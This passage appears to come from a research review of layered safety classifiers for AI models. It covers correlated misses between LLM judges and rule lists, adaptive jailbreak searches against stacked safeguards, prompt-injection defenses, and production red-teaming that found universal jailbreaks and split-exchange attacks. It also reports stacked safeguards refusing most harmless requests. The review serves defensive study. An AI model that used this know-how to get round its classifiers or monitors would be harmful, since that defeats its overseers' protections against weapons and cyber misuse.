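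Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, the closest thing in the study to a specialist in one type of harm. It lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. On the collection that covers cloud systems, the pack caught 15 more dangerous actions, but all four judges had already caught every one of them. The pack caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed, while the crude list of 50 patterns caught nine such actions despite its 86% miss rate. One pack doesn't show that new specialists are usually redundant, but it does show that a classifier's test score can improve without the whole system catching anything more.

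The rules' low overlap with the judges also has a drawback, because it extends to false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rules raised 17 false alarms, and no judge in the main panel shared more than one of them. Blocking every action flagged by either the rules or one of these judges would therefore block at least 16 more harmless actions (6.5%) than using the judge alone. The equivalent-layers measure does not count these extra false alarms. A judge adjusted to block that many more harmless actions might also catch more dangerous ones, so part of the rules' advantage over a fourth judge may come from being allowed more false alarms.

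Using a judge from a different vendor brought no clear gain. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44 equivalent layers, slightly above the 1.22 to 1.32 of the Claude pairs, but Yang has no record of the exact version or settings used for the GPT-5.5 verdicts. A DeepSeek judge with complete records scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the four other judges, lowest with GPT-5.5, and 1.83 when paired with the rules. These results agree with Kohli's and suggest that a classifier's method matters more than who built it, but they cover only two methods. Yang did not test probes or fine-tuned guard models.

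### Unfamiliar actions

The rules had an advantage on most of the test set because their developers had tuned them on one of its three collections and patched them with cases from another. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two collections but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud systems, databases and software supply chains.

Independence helps much less at that miss rate, since even an independent classifier that misses 53% of attacks lets through about half of what its partner misses. The rules and judges scored 1.75 to 2.05 equivalent layers on this collection, but the floor was 1.54 to 1.73 because their miss rates were so unequal. The collection has only 87 dangerous actions, too few to tell whether the misses were independent.

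Yang also tested a set of risky command-line scripts from another team. The rules missed 77% of the 558 scripts that all three Claude judges rated, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. To compare pairs with different floors, Yang rescaled the results so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. On the original test set, pairs of the rules and a judge had scored 0.86 to 1.10.

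Errors by rules and judges therefore still overlapped less than errors by different judges, but they were no longer nearly independent on the new data. A developer who had relied on multiplying error rates after the first test would have overestimated the protection on the second. Most of the scripts seem to have been hard for both rules and judges, as expected under the difficulty model when a test contains attacks that no classifier is equipped to detect.

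### Does a referral to a human count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges did so for between 2 and 17. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions:

- GPT-5.5 went from being by far the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its misses no longer seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses.
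- Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different vendor fell by about half.
- As a fourth judge, it added 13 catches instead of 21, because eight of them had been referrals.
- On one of the three collections, rules with a judge beat two judges clearly in all 12 comparisons instead of six.

Counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 every time. This way of counting may be right for a company with enough reviewers to examine each case properly, though Yang has no data on how well human reviewers would do. In a system with no reviewer, an action marked "review" either goes ahead or waits indefinitely. If a system can refer actions for review, its published joint miss rate is hard to interpret unless it is reported both ways, with referrals counted as catches and as misses.

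### Independence and difficulty

The near-zero correlation between rules and judges does not prove that their misses are independent. Before collecting the new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang decided that a claim of independence would require strong evidence that the odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. This ratio is the odds that the rules miss an action the judge also misses, divided by the odds that they miss an action the judge catches, and it equals 1 if the misses are unrelated. None of the four pairs met the standard.

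The main reason is that there were so few joint misses. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data are consistent with any ratio from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ between −0.3 and 0.3, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. Yang therefore rejected the looser standard and concluded only that the study had detected no dependence. The difference between rules and judges is clear only when all three collections are combined. Within each collection, the margins of error mostly overlap.

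Testing for independence becomes harder as classifiers improve, because there are fewer joint misses to count. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take many thousands of dangerous actions, far more than Yang had.

It is also unclear why the judges' misses overlap. They might share a particular flaw, or some actions might be hard for any judge. Yang tested one such flaw, trouble with disguised (encoded or indirect) commands, and found that pairs of judges jointly missed these less often than other commands. This evidence is weak because no pair jointly missed more than three disguised commands.

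To estimate the effect of difficulty, Yang rated each action by the share of classifiers outside a given pair that missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how referrals were counted and whether the ratings included the rules. Including the rules lowered the estimate, because their misses are a weak indicator of what a judge finds hard. Each rating used only two or three classifiers, so the ratings are crude, and better ones might explain more of the overlap. The unexplained part is therefore not evidence that the judges share a flaw.

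## Measurements against an attacker who adapts

Yang warns that two layers may look nearly independent on a fixed test set yet give no protection against an attack aimed at the actions both would miss. An attacker who searches for such inputs also makes "failing together" harder to define, because they can use a different prompt against each safeguard.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

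Alotaibi and Ahmed measure how often attacks succeed against each safeguard alone, how often safeguards fail together when all receive the same prompts, and how often attacks succeed against the full stack.

An invented example shows why none of these measures can replace the others. An attacker tries ten harmful requests against each of two safeguards separately. The attacker finds working prompts for the same eight requests against both, but uses different prompts for each safeguard. The safeguards overlap completely by the first measure. But if each safeguard blocks all the prompts that beat the other, no prompt beats both, and the second measure is zero.

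Neither result shows what happens when both safeguards run at once. The attacker then needs prompts that beat both, which the separate searches did not target. Such prompts may exist for anywhere from none to all of the eight requests. The attacker might also succeed on a ninth request if the separate searches missed it by chance, or if one safeguard alters the prompt before the other receives it. Similarly, when He and colleagues attacked three image detectors, examples made against one often failed on another, but a joint attack beat all three.

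### Seven safeguards and a control with none

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, not all of them classifiers, on two open models with seven billion parameters each. Most of their results come from Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak. Llama 2, the second model, refuses far more readily. The safeguards are:

- a likelihood filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable;
- an anomaly statistic, which flags odd-looking text without using any model;
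- a guard model that checks both prompts and responses;
- two probes, one reading a middle layer of the protected model and one an early layer;
- a refusal prompt, which is a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

They differ by mechanism, and none specializes in one type of attack or harm, so the study can't show whether dividing the work by attack type would do better.

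Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search that made repeated attempts, for each of 100 harmful requests, to get past one safeguard and obtain a harmful answer in a single turn. They adapted the search to each safeguard and ran it three times with different random choices, then did three runs against the model with no safeguard. The table gives the results on Vicuna, including those of a second kind of search discussed below.

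| Safeguard | First search succeeds | Second search succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The runs without a safeguard are the study's key control. The successes of any two of these runs correlate at an average φ of 0.62, even though there is no safeguard to create a shared blind spot. Some requests are easier to get answered, so separate runs tend to succeed on the same ones. A correlation between two safeguards therefore shows a weakness shared by the safeguards themselves only if φ is clearly higher than 0.62.

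Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found none whose failures are clearly more correlated than the outcomes of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The pairs' φ values range from 0.49 to 0.65, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses without this control. Five pairs exceed 0.62 by at most 0.03, but the control's own three values range from 0.56 to 0.66.

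They also measured how much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the requests. Accounting for how often the unprotected model answered each request lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty explained 83% of the correlation under a second method, a statistical model in which it is the only thing the safeguards share. Both figures are higher than Yang's estimates for language-model judges, which used a much cruder measure of difficulty.

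Errors in judging the answers do not seem to have produced this result. A language model labeled each answer as harmful or not, and one of the two researchers checked 618 answers, mostly ones that were hard for the model to judge. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the control to 0.59, and no pair exceeded it.

A φ of about 0.6 is far from zero, so the safeguards do not fail independently. These pairs also provide little evidence about safeguards that work, because five of the six safeguards in them barely changed the attack's success rate. Comparing two of those five is much like comparing two runs against the unprotected model.

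### Why correlation is unmeasurable for a strong safeguard

The six pairs that include the guard model have φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values are weak evidence that the safeguards fail independently. The attack got past the guard model on only about 3 requests in 100, compared with about 74 for most of the others. With rates that unequal, φ can't exceed about 0.10, even when the other safeguard also fails on all three requests. If the other safeguard stops just one of the three, φ falls to −0.03, so a single request can determine whether the pair appears to overlap completely or hardly at all.

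For the guard model and the likelihood filter, φ is 0.11, about the highest value possible given their success rates. The filter missed every request that the guard model missed, so adding it would have stopped none of them.

More data would help, but collecting it would be slow, since observing 100 failures at a rate of 3% takes more than 3,000 requests, each with its own search. If a safeguard never fails, φ is undefined. The method therefore works best on weak safeguards, which a developer has the least reason to use. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe measuring effective safeguards as an open problem.

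### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the final prompt for each request from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They then tested all 800 prompts on every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800, the anomaly statistic blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. The filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model, because neither blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such comparisons, since a high φ could otherwise be mistaken for evidence that two mechanisms share a blind spot.

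The same problem affects measurements of transfer. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 72% of the time against the safeguard they were made for and 70% against the others. These close rates mostly reflect safeguards that gave the attacker nothing to adapt to, so they are weaker evidence of transfer than similar rates would be in the experiments on image detectors.

The safeguards that blocked none of the adaptive search's prompts would have looked useful in a test with fixed prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were asked plainly, but none of the prompts that the search had tuned against it. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack, but none from the new search.

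### Attacking the assembled stack

When all seven safeguards ran together, the attack succeeded on about 2% of requests, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show whether the other six added any protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the stack without the guard model.

That attack succeeded on 57% of requests. Someone with only the separate results would have predicted 47%, the share of requests on which the attack beat each of the six safeguards individually. The attack succeeded on 65% of requests against the best single safeguard, so stacking all six lowered the success rate by about 7 points instead of the expected 17. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

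Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Luck in the search could explain much of it without any interaction. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, and with φ at 0.62 they both succeed on about

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

These runs had no safeguard, but someone who mistook them for tests of two safeguards would predict that stacking the two cuts the attack's success rate from 74% to 67%. For three of the four real pairs of safeguards, the success rates predicted from the separate results were 65% to 67%, but the measured rates were 72% to 76%.

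Chance could also explain the six-safeguard prediction. With the spread of difficulty that Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated, six runs against the unprotected model would all succeed on slightly less than half of the requests, close to the predicted 47%. Each separate search fails on some requests by chance, and every added safeguard brings another search that can fail. Combining separate results will therefore make a stack look more effective than it is, even if its safeguards never affect one another.

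In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also attacked whole combinations, this time of defenses against prompt injection in AI agents. They first tested 65 combinations of one to four defenses on fixed attacks. For three of these combinations, they then tailored 100 attacks to the complete set of defenses and replayed the same attacks against an unprotected agent.

| Combination | Fixed attacks succeed | Tailored attacks succeed | Same tailored attacks with no defense | Harmless tasks completed |
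|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside text, limits on tools | 0.4% | 8% | 18% | 77.5% |
| Check on actions, cleaning of tool results | 0% | 11% | 44% | 50% |
| Four defenses | 0% | 8% | 14% | 5% |

All three combinations looked nearly perfect against the fixed attacks. The results for the tailored attacks are harder to compare across rows because each combination faced its own attacks. The second combination had the highest attack success rate of the three, but relative to the unprotected agent it stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks, while the four defenses stopped less than half.

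In a further test, the attacker could use the results of earlier attempts and had at most five tries per task. The attacker beat each combination in one task out of eight or ten. These samples are too small to rank the combinations, but they show that this attacker could beat even the combinations that had stopped every fixed attack.

### Harmless requests that the whole stack refuses

Interactions between safeguards show up much more clearly in false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests when used together. When each safeguard was used alone, only 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one of them. The combination therefore refused 23 requests that no single safeguard would have refused.

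Luck in a search can't explain this, because the harmless requests involve no search and the gap was the same in all three repeats. Two of the safeguards change the text or instructions the model receives. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the probes then read activations that these changes have affected.

These requests are harmless counterparts of the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. The middle-layer probe, for example, had a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions but blocked 26% of these look-alikes. The full stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals.

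Chen and colleagues examined why an agent protected by their four-defense combination completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 for the unprotected agent. They attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defenses and only 6 to a single defense. In a similar combination, one defense marked text from outside sources so that the agent would not treat it as instructions. The marks also changed a file's identification number, so the agent could no longer find the file.

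Developers can recover some of this lost usefulness through better engineering. One defense had been removing information that another could have used. When Chen and colleagues preserved that information, the four-defense combination completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and the fixed attacks still never succeeded. Before this change, the combination had looked secure partly because the agent could do very little, whether harmful or harmless.

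### A second attack and a second model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study with a different search, in which a language model writes the prompts. This search tried about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first, and succeeded far less often against the unprotected model and most of the safeguards. But it succeeded on 19% of requests against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first search.

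They point out that more attempts can't explain this result, since the second search made only a thirtieth as many as the first. They think the guard model correctly classifies prompts from the first search as jailbreaks but misclassifies many from the second as ordinary requests.

The guard model also gave almost no measurable protection against the second search, whose success rate was 19% with the guard model and 22% with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had been useless against the first search, cut the second's success rate to 7%. A developer who tested with only one search could therefore drop a safeguard that works against the other. Keeping both safeguards seems sensible, although an attacker could combine the two kinds of search.

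The main finding about correlation held with the second search. The control φ was 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, again by 0.03.

Llama 2 was less informative because the first search succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards. The control's three φ values were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too far apart to compare with any pair. After two of the three runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.50 value. No pair exceeded it, so it seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run produced the two lower values and undid that confirmation, which shows that a control based on a single pair of runs can mislead. Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation on Llama 2, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

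The full stack stopped all 300 attempts on Llama 2, but it also refused every harmless request in both test sets. Llama 2 on its own refused half of the look-alikes. Without the guard model, the attack succeeded on 6.3% of requests, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate results. The best of the six safeguards, used alone, allowed 5.3%.

Results on the second model, Llama 2, also showed that a detector can block many prompts but prevent few successful attacks. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The anomaly statistic blocked 295, including many that would have succeeded.

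Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The exact rates are unlikely to apply to newer systems, which have stronger safeguards and refusals. These would also make correlations harder to measure, as they did on Llama 2.

### An earlier version with a different reading

In an earlier version of their study, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported positive φ, from 0.30 to 0.75, for all 15 pairs they could measure. They concluded that safeguards with different mechanisms fail on overlapping requests, and recommended φ as a guide to which ones to combine.

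In that version, searches against different safeguards shared the same random numbers. This was a flaw because if two safeguards neither blocked anything nor influenced the search, both searches would run identically and find the same prompts. Their results would then differ only through inconsistent grading, and φ would measure the effect of the shared random numbers instead of a shared weakness. The revised version gives each search its own random numbers.

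After the flaw was fixed, all 15 pairs still have positive φ, and the lowest value is higher than before. The interpretation changed mainly because the revised version adds runs without a safeguard, which show how much correlation to expect anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed no longer claim that a designer can use φ to choose which of these safeguards to combine.

In the earlier version, the assembled stack seemed stronger than its parts suggested. Separate results for the six safeguards without the guard model implied that the attack would succeed on 19% of requests, but a direct attack on the stack succeeded on none. In the revised version, the stack is weaker than the separate results suggest.

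Stricter thresholds may explain part of the earlier result. Alotaibi and Ahmed first set the thresholds using the same harmless requests on which they measured false refusals. When they used outside instructions instead, the attack's success against the anomaly statistic rose from 35% to 64%. The finding about false refusals still held after the revision. The earlier full stack refused 81% of harmless requests, while only 52% drew a refusal from any single safeguard.

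### How far fixed attacks overstate protection

Other 2026 studies, using different safeguards, also found that a stack's results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) report some of the best results for combinations, but against attacks that do not adapt. They chose five attacks that worked well on unprotected models and tested combinations of 15 defenses against them. The three combinations they recommend cut attack success by 87% to 97% on the models used for selection, and by 85% to 100% on two newer ones.

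Even with these fixed attacks, some defenses' failures overlapped. Two guard models that check responses cut attack success by 67% and 71% separately, and by 84% together. If their failures were unrelated, the combined reduction should have been about 90%. The comparison is rough because each figure is an average over five attacks and the attacker had several tries per request. Luo and Han acknowledge that selecting attacks using unprotected models may leave out attacks that target a particular defense.

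*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 100 harmful requests.

| Attacker | No defense | Layered defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Several attempts, without seeing the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Up to ten attempts, using the replies | 72 | 48 |

The layered defense let through 11 requests in the fixed test and 48 against an adaptive attacker. Most of the increase occurred even when the attacker never saw a reply, so repeated, varied attempts did much more damage than learning from the model's answers. Hiding information about blocked requests would therefore have helped only a little.

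The study also measured overlap between two defenses that give the model extra instructions for handling a prompt. When the adaptive attacker succeeded on a request against one defense, it also succeeded against the other 73% of the time. This figure resembles Alotaibi and Ahmed's first quantity and needs the same control. With no defense, the attacker succeeded on 72 of the 100 sampled requests, so an overlap of 73% is weak evidence of a shared flaw.

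The layered defense was the strongest option but the least efficient. For each percentage point of added false refusals, the best single instruction lowered attack success by 11.7 points, the other instruction by 6.3, and the layered defense by 2.9.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests three layers of defense for a system that answers questions using retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. The layers cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1% when the attacker ignored the defense, but gave little or no benefit when the attacker adapted to it. The adaptive attacker succeeded 62% of the time with the layers and 56% without them. On a second set of questions, the rates were 85% with the layers and 86% without them.

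The third layer of that system compares the answers of three models, and it sometimes discarded a good document only because the models worded their answers differently. This happened on 11 of 100 questions with no planted documents. Losing correct evidence may help explain how a defended system could do worse than an undefended one.

Layered defenses can still limit the damage from attacks they fail to stop. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a secret an adaptive attacker could extract, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each defense that relied on the model's own behavior, the worst leak was at least 0.9. Combining such defenses kept the worst leak to 0.10 over 5,000 attacks.

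In the same study, a longer test found more frequent and larger leaks. One defense leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds, with a worst case of 0.05. After 277 rounds, the rate was 3.8% and the worst case was 0.95. A developer who stopped after 25 rounds would have thought the defense could leak only trivial amounts.

A defender may be able to detect an adaptive attack on one classifier by its unusual disagreement with the others, even when no single score is alarming. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tuned inputs against one of four classifiers at a time and found that the other three then disagreed strongly with it. The disagreement was about as clear between classifiers from the same model family as between those from different families, though four models are too few to settle whether family matters. The experiment did not test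 inputs tuned against all the classifiers at once, an attack that would aim to remove this disagreement.

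## Red-teaming of production classifier systems

Red-teaming campaigns on commercial systems test stronger models and safeguards than the academic experiments did, and Anthropic has published the most detail about these campaigns. Its Constitutional Classifiers are mostly guard models, trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The published campaigns tested how well the classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

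The red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Such a method would help someone who needs assistance with many steps far more than a trick that works once.

### One classifier for prompts and one for responses

The first generation had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, described its design to them, and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

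The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. A later version with far fewer false refusals cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the red-teamers did not attack that version.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
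|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Trained refusals | 14% |
| Trained refusals and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The response classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier, so the two did not miss all the same attacks. If their misses were independent, the response classifier without the prompt classifier would let through a quarter of the 14%, or 3.5%. The comparison does not include that setup, so it can't show whether the misses were independent.

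Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug: the system could send up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier flagged an answer. A fault like this can defeat every classifier that reads the response, even if the classifiers are very different, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

### Attacks that look harmless in halves

Later testing of a prompt classifier paired with a response classifier found attacks in which neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself, and each classifier checked only one of the two.

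Such attacks also tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. This did not reassure them much, because the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the response. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the pair in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier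 got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

One classifier that saw the whole exchange thus seems to have done better than two that each saw part of it. But some of the improvement may come from size, since the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old response classifier and the new system cost about 50% more to run. The counts are also small. If both systems had been equally vulnerable per query, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would have fallen in the second campaign by chance about a quarter of the time.

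Cunningham and colleagues mention that an exchange classifier could work alongside a separate response classifier, but they chose the simpler design. So their results don't show whether a response classifier would still add anything when the exchange classifier can read the whole exchange.

### Combining a probe with a fine-tuned model

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two fine-tuned models and then tried probes. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two fine-tuned models, one about a third the size of the other. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training, and set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a collection of public conversations.

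The probe did better than the smaller model and nearly as well as the larger one, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger model's gave the lowest attack success rate of any combination. Averaging the two fine-tuned models' scores gave only a modest improvement.

A likely reason is that the probe and the larger model ranked the attacks by suspiciousness less similarly than the two fine-tuned models did. All three detectors learned from the same distribution of examples, and the probe even learned from scores that another fine-tuned classifier had assigned to those examples. The probe's different judgments therefore probably come from reading activations instead of text. This fits Yang's finding that changing the method reduced shared misses more than changing the vendor did.

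This is good evidence that the two detectors complement each other, but it does not give their joint miss rate. A rank correlation covers every attack, including those both detectors catch easily, so they could rank attacks quite differently and still miss the same few. The test also used fixed transcripts, so it may not show how the detectors handle attacks tuned to them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a probe that blocked most plain requests failed against prompts tuned to it.

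The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade that combines the two scores for exchanges the probe flags:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × model's score

These scores are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Combining log-odds gives extreme verdicts more influence than averaging probabilities does, so a confident miss does more harm. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% and the model puts it at 1%, the combined probability is about 30%, while a weighted average of the two probabilities would be 50%. Combining log-odds also reduces false alarms. Over a month of production traffic, the system refused only 0.05% of queries.

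Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one serious vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but no method that got answers to all eight questions.

### How much the vulnerability counts can show

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first is their own version of the original pair.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (pair = 100) |
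|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and fine-tuned model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If each query is treated as an independent trial, one success in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate between about one in 8 million and one in 36,000. The pair's rate, about one in 53,000, lies within that range. Queries aren't independent, since people build on their earlier attempts, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

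The campaigns also differed in which model the classifiers guarded, which could affect the counts. The pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters much, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top bounty to $35,000. These changes should have made serious vulnerabilities easier to find. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged red-teamers from reporting methods that got answers to six or seven. All the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

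Red-teaming results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two fine-tuned models, despite 569,000 queries. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a first tier of fast classifiers judges only whether a conversation concerns either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, some of these classifiers read activations. If any first-tier classifier flags the conversation, a reasoning model decides which kind of threat, if any, the response falls under and blocks the response if it is high-risk.

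This is an any-flag rule inside a cascade. Any of several classifiers can flag the topic, but one reasoning model then decides whether the response is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges rather than sensitive topics. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers that can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak (83.6%). With all safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. For this attack, the other safeguards stopped most of what the model's trained refusals did not. The rate fell to zero after further changes, but that figure covers only the attack OpenAI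 had already found.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success. In every round of testing up to launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, that seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

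GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has much the same tiers. Four private red-teaming firms tested it and could see blocking decisions at different stages. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting around the company's policies while leaving the model able to do the task. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could use the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. The company says it has added protections against them. The different outcomes may reflect the searchers' access and methods as much as the strength of the safeguards.

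SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded model on biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. It also answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more readily overall.

A classifier that reads a whole exchange still has only part of the evidence if the harm is spread over several conversations. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes harmful projects that users assemble from individually permitted steps. OpenAI has therefore widened the context its monitors use for users it considers high-risk.

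### A targeted fix for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that it deliberately set to block many harmless cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon still got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later and that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the government had relaxed the controls.

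Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained an improved classifier to target the reported behavior. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

Developers often build a specialist this way, by training it against an attack that someone has already found. The 99% figure therefore shows that the fix works, but it gives little information about how well the specialist would handle the next attack. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak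 for Fable 5.

### Effort as the measure

Government testers mostly report how much effort a jailbreak takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. According to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's findings, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

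Measuring effort shows how much work a real attacker has to do, but that amount can fall suddenly when someone automates the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A low success rate for familiar attacks is also weak evidence of how much effort a new attack would take. In 2025, researchers found that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against an open-source pipeline of layered classifiers, on requests where ordinary attacks had never succeeded.

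### Which classifiers failed together?

If a system uses an any-flag rule, blocking whatever at least one classifier flags, a successful attack on the complete system shows that every classifier missed it. This doesn't follow for a cascade, where one classifier may never have received the attack, or for averaged scores, where another classifier's low score may have outweighed a warning.

Blocked attempts can also show that a system depended on a single classifier, when that classifier stopped an attack all the others would have missed. A count of successful attacks leaves this out. Bounty programs therefore give good evidence of the worst attacks people found and how long they took, but very little evidence of overlap between classifiers.

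OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 monitors come closer to counting shared misses. The company measured how many dangerous cases the monitoring system caught from the prompt, from the response, and overall. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, which assumes that misses are independent.

| Field | Caught from prompt | Caught from response | Caught overall | Missed overall | Missed if independent |
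|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
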